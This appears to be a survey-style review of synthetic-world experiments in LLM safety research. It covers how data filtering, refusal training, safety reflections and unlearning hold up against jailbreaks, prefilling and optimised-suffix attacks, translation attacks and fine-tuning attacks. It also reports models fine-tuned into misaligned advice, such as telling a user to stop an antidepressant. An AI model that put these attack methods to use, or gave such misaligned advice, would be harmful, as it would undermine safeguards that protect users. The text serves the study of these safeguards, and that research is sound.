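A model that can't work back from an outcome to its cause will seem safe under any treatment. Showing the model a larger share of other facts in reverse often doesn't help. The next-token models of Coda-Forno and colleagues scored near 0% whether about 40%, 50% or 99% of facts appeared in both directions. In *RECALL* (2025), a model that saw half of a set of invented relations in reverse also scored 0 on the other half.

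The successful attacks in MedSafetyWorld therefore seem unlikely to be due to its share of reverse examples. Setting that share to zero would be a useful check.

A model can also fail a reverse test because it has had little practice at producing the names. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) controls for this in a world of invented celebrities with 120 training examples that ask for a random name without giving any description. The model therefore practises producing the names without learning which description belongs to which person.

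Another control is to withhold the reverse sentences for some harmless facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), the training text always puts the name first for one group of invented celebrities and uses both orders for another group. The test covers only the first group.

MedSafetyWorld could include a similar group of safe outcomes that never appear in reverse sentences. The model would see the same kinds of text about them as about unsafe outcomes but have no reason to refuse, so its accuracy on them would show how well it can fill in a missing reverse fact. If that accuracy were high but the ASR were low, the model would be refusing to use an ability it had. If both were low, the low ASR would reflect inability. Removing the co-occurrence sentences for half of the group would also show whether those sentences contain the answers,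 without requiring another model.

### The density of the graph

An unsafe outcome in MedSafetyWorld has about 13 single causes on average, and an attack succeeds if the model outputs any of them. The attack success rate can therefore overstate the model's ability to identify causes.

Suppose a model can recover each link from an outcome back to a cause with probability *q*, independently of the others, and answers correctly whenever it has recovered at least one. Its ASR is then

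1 − (1 − *q*)¹³.

An ASR of 30.60% requires a *q* of only about 2.8%. In a world with one cause per outcome, the same *q* would give an ASR of about 2.8%, and the experimenter might report that filtering nearly works. This is only a rough illustration, because real models don't recover links independently and don't always know which of their guesses are right. Comparing the ASR with random guessing doesn't correct for the number of causes per outcome. The experimenter would need to measure how many individual links the model recovers, or repeat the experiment with a different number of causes per outcome.

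Density also affects whether models can combine facts. To study this, *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) generated graphs from logical rules, such as "a father's father is a grandfather", and replaced all names with random numbers. Models were trained on some of the links and tested on others that followed from the rules, with ten options per question.

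Models did better in graphs with more types of relation, and generally worse in graphs with more entities when there were few rules and relations. Increasing the share of training links that could be deduced from other links helped at first, but further increases made little difference. An experimenter could make the same kind of model look good or bad at inferring unsafe facts by choosing these settings, so a general claim about inference needs results from more than one graph.

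### Model size and training time

Wang, Tan and colleagues found that, for each graph, using a larger model improved these inferences only up to a certain size. Models above that size could match the best result, but got worse if trained for too long, because they overfitted to the training links.

The smallest sufficient size depended on a measure of the graph's complexity, which they call graph search entropy:

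*H* = *N*(log λ + *R*).

*N* is the number of entities. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, the table of which entities are linked. It grows with the number of possible routes through the graph. *R* is the average uncertainty about which type of relation someone wandering through the graph will follow next. Each extra bit of *H* required about 124 more parameters. The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the synthetic graphs and came close to the right model size for a real graph with 14,505 entities.

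These numbers don't apply directly to MedSafetyWorld, whose random links follow no such rules, but overfitting could still distort a comparison of model sizes. Larger models might make fewer unsafe inferences only because they trained for too long on a small world. To check, the experimenter can train models of several sizes, save copies during training, and compare each model's best copy as well as its final one. Li and colleagues varied model size in their web-text experiments but not in MedSafetyWorld.

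An undertrained model can also look safe. Zucchet and colleagues' models quickly learned which attribute values were common, then learned almost nothing about individuals for a long period, the length of which was nearly proportional to the number of people. If an experimenter doubled the number of drugs but not the training time, the ASR might fall because the model had not yet learned what the drugs do.

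Later training can also erase knowledge. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new people, it lost much of what it knew about the original ones within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on people from the pretraining data did not have this effect. Safety training that introduces new facts could therefore lower the ASR by making the model forget what it knew. In MedSafetyWorld, an experimenter can check for both problems after each stage of training by asking the model what the dangerous drugs do, which is a permitted question.

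### The held-out split

A test of generalisation depends on what the experimenter leaves out of training. Li and colleagues held out some of MedSafetyWorld's questions but don't say whether they kept all questions about the same edge in the same split. Their settings list ten templates per edge in the fine-tuning data, so a random split could put one wording of a question in the training data and another in the test.

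Even if each edge were kept together, a held-out harmful question would often concern an outcome that the model had already learned to refuse to discuss, because an average outcome has 13 single causes and about half of the sampled edges also become reverse questions. Refusing such a question would show that the model remembers which outcomes are forbidden, not that it recognises a new danger.

Holding out whole outcomes is the obvious control, but it would require changing the synthetic world. The program labels outcomes as unsafe at random, so a model has little basis for judging an outcome it has never seen labelled. If the experimenter grouped outcomes into types and gave each type one label, the model could learn that a type is unsafe and judge new outcomes of that type accordingly.

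The answer format also affects how accurate guessing is. Guessing gives 10% accuracy in Wang, Tan and colleagues' ten-option test, 25% when a model chooses among four celebrities, and about 0.13% when it has to name a cause in MedSafetyWorld. A score of 30% would therefore be close to guessing in the celebrity test but well above it in MedSafetyWorld.

### The choice of attack

A single weak attack can miss almost everything a model can reveal, as the effect of the opening word in MedSafetyWorld shows. Trying many attacks and keeping the best one solves this problem, but that attack may work well only on the model used to find it.

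Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on a second model 67% of the time when both came from the same pretraining run, but only 27% when they came from separate runs on the same data. When one template beat another by 10–20 points on one model, their order was reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from a separate run on the same data.

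Choosing an attack by its success on one model can bias a comparison between treatments. If an experimenter looks for the best attack on the baseline model and then uses it on a model trained with a new safety method, the attack will probably suit the baseline better, and the new method will look safer than it is. A fairer approach is to search equally hard for the best attack on each treatment, then measure attack success rates on new training runs not used in the search.

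### Controls for each choice

| Choice | Risk | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings per fact | The model memorises sentences but can't use the facts | Ask permitted questions in wordings new to those facts |
| Sentence form | The form reveals the topic or safety label | Use each form with both labels, and swap forms between topics |
| Number of training runs | Chance looks like an effect of the treatment | Repeat pretraining several times per treatment |
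| Length and format | A surface difference looks like an effect of safety content | Match lengths, and add meaningless text in the same format |
| Share of reverse examples | Inability looks like safety | Withhold reverse sentences for some safe outcomes |
| Density of the graph | Many correct answers make a weak ability look strong | Measure recovery of individual links, and vary the number of causes |
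| Model size and training time | Overfitting, unfinished learning or forgetting looks like safety | Compare sizes and saved copies, and test permitted knowledge at each stage |
| Held-out split | The test repeats cases from training | Hold out whole outcomes, with labels the model can infer |
| Attack | The attack suits one model better than another | Search equally hard for each treatment, then test on new runs |

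## Paired experiments in synthetic worlds and natural text

Good controls can show that an effect is real in a synthetic world, but not that it also occurs in models trained on natural text. Researchers have to test that with a second experiment outside the synthetic world. Several safety studies report both experiments, and the results usually agree, though often only loosely.

### Four grades of transfer

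Suppose that filtering lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 80% to 40% in an invented world, and that another method lowers it to 20%. An experiment on natural text could match this result in four ways:

- Direction: filtering lowers the ASR there too.
- Internal signature: the same change inside the model accompanies the lower ASR, such as separate clusters of activations for safe and unsafe requests.
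- Ranking: the other method again beats filtering.
- Number: the invented world correctly predicts how far the ASR falls, either directly or through a formula.

A match in direction is the easiest to get by luck. If an effect can only go up or down, an uninformative synthetic experiment will get the direction right about half the time, but it will rank five methods correctly only once in 120 tries. A matching internal signature is a different kind of evidence because it suggests that the effect has the same cause in both settings, and it can occur even when the effect sizes differ greatly.

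### Refusal in Llama

Jain and colleagues checked parts of their grammar-world findings on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, comparing each pretrained model with Meta's chat version. They wrote about 50 short instructions by hand and used GPT-4 to expand them into 500 safe and 500 unsafe ones. As in the grammar world, each instruction pairs an operator with an operand, such as "design" with "cycle" or "bomb".

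In both chat models, activations for safe and unsafe instructions formed separate clusters, which the pretrained Llama-2 lacked. The difference between Llama-2's chat and pretrained weights lay mostly in directions that the pretrained weights could hardly produce. Activations for unsafe instructions had moved further from their original values than those for safe ones, and the gap grew with depth. The grammar models showed the same internal patterns, with effects in the same direction.

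It is less clear that safety training caused the match. In the grammar world, Jain and colleagues had a comparison model with more instruction training but no safety training, and its weights changed in much more ordinary directions. They had no such comparison for Llama because Meta had not released the intermediate model.

The instructions are also easier to sort than the grammar requests. Most of the printed unsafe examples have an alarming verb, such as "hijack", "steal", "injure" or "poison", and "design" is the only printed verb in both groups. A chat model could therefore produce two clusters from the verbs alone. In the grammar world, most operators are safe with some operands and unsafe with others, so a fairer test would use every verb in both safe and unsafe instructions by changing its object.

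Jain and colleagues did not run a comparable test on Llama of the best-known claim from the grammar world, that successful jailbreaks resemble safe requests inside the model, and later studies of larger models have partly contradicted it. They show that Llama-2 70B refused to explain how to design a bomb when asked in English but answered when they translated the request into Kannada, an Indian language. This confirms that the same type of attack works on a large model, but it doesn't show what happens in the model's activations. They also didn't test the ranking of the three training methods, because Meta's chat models don't provide a comparison between them.

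### Tasks and domains in larger models

In Askin and colleagues' synthetic world, misalignment spread more readily to new domains than to new tasks. They then built a closer natural-language counterpart, a grid that combines three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote prompts for each of the 12 combinations, with one aligned and one misaligned response per prompt.

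In one medical example, a user who feels well asks whether to stop taking sertraline, an antidepressant. The misaligned response advises stopping, while the aligned one advises seeing the prescribing doctor first. In a summarisation example, the passage warns against holding too much of an employer's stock, but the misaligned summary recommends doing so.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on each combination separately, using 4,100 examples, then tested every model on all 12 combinations and on 240 prompts covering 29 topics. In all three families, misalignment was usually highest when the test task matched the training task, and it varied less across domains. This matches the direction of the synthetic result.

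The training task also affected a model's overall misalignment more than the training domain did. Averaged over all 12 combinations, OLMo-3-7B gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time after training on summarisation and 62.7% after training on tutoring. Grouped by training domain instead, the averages ranged only from 45.5% to 47.9%.

The pattern has exceptions. Askin and colleagues misaligned one model on medical tutoring, and a Qwen3-14B model picked up the misalignment from it. The second model's misalignment rate was higher on medical advice (74.8%) than on medical tutoring itself (65.2%), and only 45.2% on finance tutoring, so changing the task mattered less here than changing the domain. Askin and colleagues observe that misalignment spreads strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both can involve telling the user directly what to do.

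That explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. In the synthetic world, the researchers set the similarity between tasks in advance by choosing how many steps two tasks classified in the same way. The natural tasks have no such measure, so nobody can check whether misalignment falls off with dissimilarity at the predicted rate. The synthetic experiments also used far less training, with 160 examples or fewer compared with 4,100 in the natural experiments.

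Two findings from the synthetic worlds have no counterpart in natural text: misalignment spreads further from tasks the model has learned well, and, for a hard task, it spreads further if pretraining contained more misaligned answers. Testing the second on natural text would mean pretraining several large models on different data mixtures, which Askin and colleagues call computationally prohibitive. They also write that a single direction in the activations can induce misalignment in both synthetic worlds and natural text, but the steering experiments they describe as support used the two synthetic worlds. The evidence from natural text comes mainly from other groups, including Wang and colleagues, who studied GPT-4o.

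Some findings from natural text have no matching experiment in a synthetic world. Prompts that left more room for a harmful but coherent answer produced more misalignment, even within one task and domain. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on aligned answers from almost any of the 12 combinations brought its misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it.

Askin and colleagues also trained student models on a misaligned teacher's answers to ordinary prompts, after a judge model had removed the misaligned ones. Llama-3.1-8B students still gave misaligned answers 29.8% of the time on average, compared with 52.1% for their teachers. The average was 41.2% when the students wrote the training text themselves and the teacher only scored each token. A synthetic version of this experiment would be useful because a judge model can miss some misaligned answers, while a program that applies the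 rule can remove them all.

### Adding toxic text to make a model less toxic

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a separate group from MedSafetyWorld's, uses a toy world to motivate the counterintuitive idea that pretraining a model on some toxic text can make its toxicity easier to remove later. The argument concerns how a model organises what it has learned.

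Models often represent a feature, such as whether a text is toxic, as a direction in the space of their activations. If a model has more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, and some must overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. In two dimensions, three evenly spaced directions each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move to within 20° of each other and the remaining one is at right angles to the line midway between them, the pair's entanglement rises to 0.94 and the remaining one's falls to 0.17.

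When the directions for two features overlap, changing one feature also changes the other. Suppose the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal language. Moving an activation 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units away from informality. A developer who wants to change only toxicity would therefore like its direction to overlap little with those of other features.

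The toy world consists of sequences from three Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Each chain contributes four distinct sequences, for 12 features in total, but the model's main internal channel has only four dimensions. Any arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions must leave at least one with an entanglement of 0.43 or more.

Li, Chen and colleagues made one chain rarer than the others and trained ten models for each level of rarity. The common features had an average entanglement of about 0.8. The rare features were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards that average as the training data included more of them. By analogy, a model trained on carefully filtered text might have a poorly separated representation of toxicity.

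In the natural-text experiment, they trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum whose posts they treated as almost completely toxic. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained two models for each share. They then reduced toxicity by steering, in which they found the 30 attention heads whose activity best predicted toxicity and shifted those heads' activations away from it as the model generated text.

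The table compares models trained on data with 0% and 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity is an automatic rater's score, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts, many of which target minority groups. Loss is the prediction error on ordinary web text, so a higher loss means steering has damaged the model more.

| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
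|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, which was trained without it. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it lost much less of its general ability. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where the 4chan model had a toxicity score of 20.09 and a loss of 2.65, compared with 20.41 and 2.72 for the clean model.

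Other methods gave mixed support. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduced toxicity to 27.45 in the model with 10% 4chan posts, compared with 38.86 in the clean model, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left the two models less than two points apart. Li, Chen and colleagues also ran an optimised-suffix attack on 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack drew harmful completions from the 4chan model on 38.5% of requests and from the clean model on 46%. That difference is about 1.5 times its sampling error, so it could easily be chance.

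The effect therefore runs in the direction expected from the toy world only until 4chan posts make up about 10% of the data. Steered toxicity was lowest at that share and rose again with more. The toy-world results did not predict this turning point, and Li, Chen and colleagues say developers would have to find the best share by experiment.

The evidence for a shared internal signature is weaker. The toy-model experiments measured overlap between features, but the Olmo-1B experiments measured how accurately a simple classifier could detect toxicity from each attention head. Higher accuracy doesn't establish that features overlap less, because a feature can be easy to detect and still overlap with others. Average accuracy was also only about one percentage point higher in a model trained with 25% 4chan posts than in the clean model, although the classifier became very accurate on more heads.

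The losses in the table don't fit the toy explanation neatly either. Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model and by 0.28 in the clean one. If toxicity overlapped less with other features in the 4chan model, the same push should have raised the loss less there than in the clean model. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the same setting may amount to a larger push in one model than in the other. Comparing the rise in loss from pushes of equal size would be a better test.

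### Removing Spanish and removing biology

Toxicity is largely a way of writing, and a developer may be content to suppress it, but developers often want a model not to have dangerous knowledge at all. Filtering can achieve this only if the filter finds nearly all the relevant text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), a method that tolerates some missed text. It directs the unwanted knowledge into a small part of the network that developers can delete afterwards.

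They first tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish versions of TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories. This is a synthetic dataset rather than a full synthetic world, because nobody specified the facts and rules behind the stories. But the researchers knew exactly which text was Spanish, and could leave some of it unlabelled to imitate a faulty filter.

The model had 64 million parameters. In each layer, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units for Spanish. Training then depended on the label:

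- Text labelled Spanish changes only the reserved parameters. The rest of the network helps to predict the next token but stays fixed.
- Text labelled English passes through the network with the reserved parameters switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the usual way.

At the end of training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved parameters to zero. If every label were correct, a filter could achieve the same result by deleting the Spanish stories. The two methods differ when some Spanish text has no label. A model trained on filtered data learns from this text as it does from any other. In a model trained with SGTM, the reserved parameters already handle Spanish, so they contribute much of the prediction on the unlabelled stories and receive most of the correction. To confirm this, the researchers measured the updates and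 found that Spanish text changed the reserved parameters much more, relative to their size, than it changed the others.

They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It fell steadily as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

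The natural-text experiment used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. Wikipedia's topic classifier supplied the labels, so the labelling errors were real. For instance, an article about medicine may contain a lot of biology without being labelled as biology. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

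They converted each model's losses into a compute penalty. A penalty of 99% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 1% of the full training compute. A high penalty is good for biology but bad for everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | About 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | About 95% | 67% | −15% |
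| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative penalties on general topics because the training time saved on biology went to more text about other subjects. SGTM removed the most biology and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but much more than the weak one.

The researchers then trained each model on biology text until it matched an ordinary model, to test how deeply each method had removed biology. This took 350 steps for both SGTM and the strict filter, 325 for the weak filter, and 50 for a model that had learned biology normally before a standard unlearning method suppressed it. By this test, SGTM was as thorough as strict filtering.

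The results pointed in the same direction in the synthetic and Wikipedia experiments, and SGTM had the best trade-off between forgetting and retaining in both. The ranking of the other methods was less stable. In the synthetic experiment, gradient routing, the older method on which SGTM is based, handled missing Spanish labels better than filtering did. On Wikipedia, its trade-off was similar to the weak filter's, but its final losses were like those of a model trained with the weak filter for only 20% of the run.

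SGTM's compute penalties in the two experiments may even roughly match. In the Spanish experiment, SGTM's final loss on English was about the same as that of a model trained with a filter that caught 99% of the Spanish, 80% of the way through its training, which is a compute penalty of about 20%. On Wikipedia, the general-topic penalties imply a figure of about 14% compared with the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues did not present the first figure as a forecast of the second, and they calculated the two in different ways, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

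The internal evidence comes only from the synthetic experiment. The paper does not repeat the measurement of updates on Wikipedia, and nobody can calculate leakage there without knowing how much biology the unlabelled articles contain. The Spanish experiment also could not have revealed the damage to neighbouring subjects, because the English and Spanish stories include nothing as close to Spanish as medicine is to biology. Adding Portuguese, and trying to keep it while removing Spanish, would have made the synthetic test harder and more realistic.

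Both models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so all these results concern how well a model predicts text. The falling leakage is encouraging for larger models, but it was measured in models with at most 64 million parameters.

### A match created by the measure

Two halves of a study can also agree because they share a flaw. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports such a flaw in its own first version. The paper tests whether a model prefers correct answers when its training text contains correct and incorrect ones equally often.

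In the synthetic experiments, small models trained on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. The errors were random in one condition, while in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. A common test compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one incorrect solution. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution was more probable in 87.4% of these comparisons when the errors were random.

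But suppose an error can take ten forms and the model merely copies the frequencies in its training text. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05, so the correct solution wins every time. Krestnikov therefore added up all the errors that the program could have generated:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors).

A model that only copies frequencies scores 50% on this measure. The 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0%, a real but much smaller preference, and smaller models showed none. When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. They scored below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, so these models showed no preference for the truth.

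The experiment on natural text used two altered versions of 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. One replaced each name with a random name of the same type, and the other made consistent swaps, such as Japan for France throughout. Models preferred the original paragraph to the randomly swapped version 69.5–71.5% of the time, and to the consistently swapped version 45.9–48.7% of the time. This seems to replicate the synthetic result cleanly.

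The 70% score against random versions is not evidence that the model prefers truth. A typical paragraph had eight names to replace, each with a great many possible substitutes, so a model that merely copied frequencies would favour the true version in nearly every comparison. Only the result for consistent swaps is interpretable, because each paragraph has just one consistently swapped version. It suggests that training doesn't filter out consistent falsehoods in natural text either, although the true and false versions differed in length and Krestnikov could not fully correct for this. The paper reports a similar result for consistent errors diluted with natural text.

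Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the first version, including the claim that models filter out errors more strongly when the false rule takes longer to describe. The flaw could be seen only because a program could list every possible error, which is rarely feasible for natural text. Before treating the two halves of a paired experiment as a match, researchers should calculate what a model with no preference would score in each.

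### Do unnatural tasks matter?

The wider dispute is whether results from very artificial text can reveal much about ordinary language models. Allen-Zhu argues that they can, largely on the evidence of Canon layers, a small component that did well both in his synthetic playground and in larger models trained on natural text. A Canon layer takes a weighted sum of the internal representations of the few tokens just before each token and adds it to that token's own representation. This lets a model pass information between neighbouring tokens with little computation, where it would otherwise use attention.

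Rankings in the playground matched those in natural text at a realistic scale, and none of the safety pairs comes close to this level of agreement. But ability doesn't necessarily transfer when rankings do, since the larger models still struggled with two-step questions.

When researchers compare two architectures, both train on the same text, so some of the effects of unnatural text cancel out. But how well a model learns a skill depends directly on what the text contains. So do most safety claims, because they concern what a model learns after someone filters its data or teaches it to refuse. The success of Canon layers, an architectural change, is therefore only weak support for safety claims.

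*An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (Davis, 2024) criticises an earlier part of the same programme. Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* trained a model the size of GPT-2 on generated school maths problems and drew broad conclusions about how language models reason. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argues that the problems are too strange to support these conclusions.

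The problems consist of sentences that begin, for example, "The number of each Jungle Jim's International Market's Cheese equals" and continue with a sum of other quantities. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers start again from 0 after 22. This makes 17 plus 13 equal 7, and seven children with 20 cookies each have two cookies in total. Davis contrasts this with an ordinary word problem about a farmer who sells milk. To solve it, a reader has to know that selling milk leaves the farmer with less milk and more money.

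Davis also disputes the claim that the dataset is highly diverse. The paper counts at least 7 billion solution templates for problems with 15 operations, which is only four or five choices per operation. Davis estimates that there are more than 10⁵⁰ meaningful English sentences of 15 words. The claim that the model generalises beyond its training data is based on problems with more operations than those in training, written in the same few sentence patterns. Davis even says that the result is not a language model at all, because it has never trained on anything resembling a language.

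Davis does accept one of the paper's main findings, that the model learns to produce the shortest solution and almost never calculates a quantity it doesn't need, and calls it rather interesting. Davis also anticipates the reply that the experiment was meant to be idealised, and asks why, in that case, it used word problems instead of plain equations modulo 23. The paper would not have drawn the criticism if its title had described it as a study of such equations.

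That seems a fair standard, and it applies well to safety worlds. Without its medical vocabulary, MedSafetyWorld tests whether a model that has read many links from A to B can name an A when given a B, and whether it obeys a rule against doing so. Described this way, the experiment still supports the finding that filtering leaves some forbidden answers recoverable, but it doesn't support a claim about how safely a model would handle patients' questions.

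Davis's objection is less convincing where it implies that unnatural text makes an experiment irrelevant. Canon layers are a counterexample, since some of the playground's tasks are just as artificial. But they do not confirm the conclusions about mathematical reasoning, which need to be tested separately on ordinary problems.

### Which pairs get published

The table grades the pairs with a natural-text half.

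| Study | Direction | Internal signature | Ranking | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Matches | Partly matches | Not tested | Not tested |
| Askin and colleagues | Matches, with exceptions | Mainly from other groups | Task outranks domain in both | Not comparable |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | Matches up to 10% toxic text | Different measures | Not tested | Turning point not predicted |
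| Shilov and colleagues | Matches | Not tested on Wikipedia | Best method matches | One rough similarity |
| Krestnikov | Matches for consistent errors only | Not tested | Not tested | Not comparable |

In every study, the synthetic and natural-text results agree at least partly in direction, but we can't infer from this how often synthetic results transfer, because authors choose which pairs to report. A team whose synthetic result doesn't hold on natural text can adjust the invented world until the two agree, or publish only one of the two experiments. Even if half of all synthetic results failed to transfer, every published pair would still match if authors left out the failures.

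A synthetic world can also match results from natural text because its designers already knew what it had to reproduce. Askin and colleagues say they designed theirs to reflect the structure of natural language, and earlier work had already shown misalignment spreading in large models. Modelling a known effect this way is sensible, but reproducing the effect is then weak evidence that the world can predict anything new. Checking its untested findings about well-learned tasks and pretraining data would be a better test.

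In the most convincing design, researchers would publish the synthetic prediction before anyone runs the natural experiment, and report the outcome whether or not the prediction held. The work on Canon layers comes closest, since Allen-Zhu published the playground results in 2025 and the tests on larger models in 2026. A test by another group would be stronger evidence, because Allen-Zhu was behind both.

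## Whether safe data is enough in natural corpora

If models can infer unsafe answers from safe data, even a perfect filter could leave a model dangerous. This claim has larger practical consequences than any other from the synthetic worlds, but no one has run a matching experiment on natural text. Li and colleagues trained models on web pages only to test their remedy, safety reflections. The best evidence on the claim comes from groups that removed a whole subject from a web corpus and measured what the models still knew.

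### Safety reflections on web text

Li and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They then fine-tuned them on a public instruction dataset that includes safety examples. They included reflections in the pretraining data for some models, in the fine-tuning data for some, and in both for some.

The prefilling attack supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful response. The table shows unsafe compliance, the share of responses that a judge model rated as showing any willingness to help.

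| Reflections in | Prefilling, HEx-PHI | Optimised suffix, DirectHarm4 | Optimised suffix, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.24% | 21.19% | 35.70% |
| Pretraining only | 65.45% | 22.37% | 60.15% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.68% | 4.89% | 7.41% |
| Both | 7.47% | 2.89% | 1.56% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the drop in compliance, about four fifths of it under the prefilling attack. Including reflections only in pretraining did not help, which Li and colleagues attribute to the large difference between the pretraining and fine-tuning data. When the fine-tuning data also contained reflections, including them in pretraining cut compliance by a further 41–79%. Including reflections in both stages also worked best in MedSafetyWorld and in web-text models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

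The web-text attack was easier to resist in one respect, because the attacker supplied only the start of a harmful answer. In MedSafetyWorld, the strongest opening was a forged "Safe" verdict. A forged verdict might do less damage in a long response, since the model keeps writing new verdicts, but that needs testing.

The protection also depends on who controls the model. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of their own examples into the attacker's data and ended each prompt with a marker that starts a reflection. When they did both, the model with reflections complied with 7.00% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmful answers. A company can take these measures if customers fine-tune the model on its servers. Without them, compliance rose to 79.50%, and even fine-tuning on harmless maths problems raised compliance from zero to 20.75%. Reflections therefore offer little protection once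 anyone can download the weights.

These experiments test the remedy but not the claim about safe data. Reflections label unsafe passages but don't remove them, so the models may have been trained on the harmful answers they gave. Adding a model trained on filtered web text would not fully solve this problem, because nobody can certify that 100 billion tokens contain no unsafe statement in any wording. A harmful answer could still come from either recall or inference.

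### SafeLM and the safest web pages

Li and colleagues cite one result from natural text in support of the claim. Prefilling and optimised-suffix attacks easily got past the safeguards of SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues trained on filtered and rewritten text. Li and colleagues call this consistent with their findings in MedSafetyWorld.

It is consistent, but it is weak evidence. SafeLM's training text included passages that a classifier had flagged as unsafe, with warning tags inserted, so the model was not trained only on safe data. Complying with a harmful request also doesn't show that a model has learned anything dangerous. For example, one of SafeLM's printed failures is a tax evasion plan that tells the user to check with a tax adviser that everything is legal.

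Maini and colleagues came closer to testing the claim. They scored web text from 0 (safest) to 5 and pretrained models on different selections of it. After safety training, they fine-tuned each model on harmless maths problems and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
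| Adding reworded versions of text scored 1–3 | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals based on text scored 4–5 | 25.1% |
| Adding lessons on why such content is harmful | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model needs some exposure to harmful topics to learn how to respond to them. The 20.0% in the last row is evidence that adding text about harm helps. The evidence that filtering alone made the model less safe is weaker, because the first two rows differ by only five points. The results of Chang and colleagues suggest that a comparison of two single models is typically off by about that much by chance.

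Still, a model trained on only the safest text complied with more than 40% of harmful requests. We would expect this if compliance is mostly a habit of answering whatever the user asks, because a model can learn that habit from harmless instructions. The compliance rate doesn't measure whether the model could work out a dangerous fact.

### Removing a whole subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models with little knowledge of biology relevant to biological weapons. They measured this knowledge directly with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for such knowledge.

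Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program searched the training text for them. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus.
2. A classifier read the other documents and decided which to remove.

The strongest filter deleted every document with two or more of the terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.

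Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original benchmark, compared with 25% for random guessing. To measure knowledge rather than test-taking skill, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also created a version in which the model is never shown the options together, and compared how probable it finds each answer. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

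They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the subject. The filtered models withstood this attack for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also did not restore the missing knowledge. The models had no refusal training, so refusals could not explain low scores.

This resistance has limits. The attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so an attacker's main difficulty would be collecting good training text. The filtered models could also use a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found that the filtered model's advantage can disappear or reverse in short attacks, so removing information does not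 by itself guarantee resistance.

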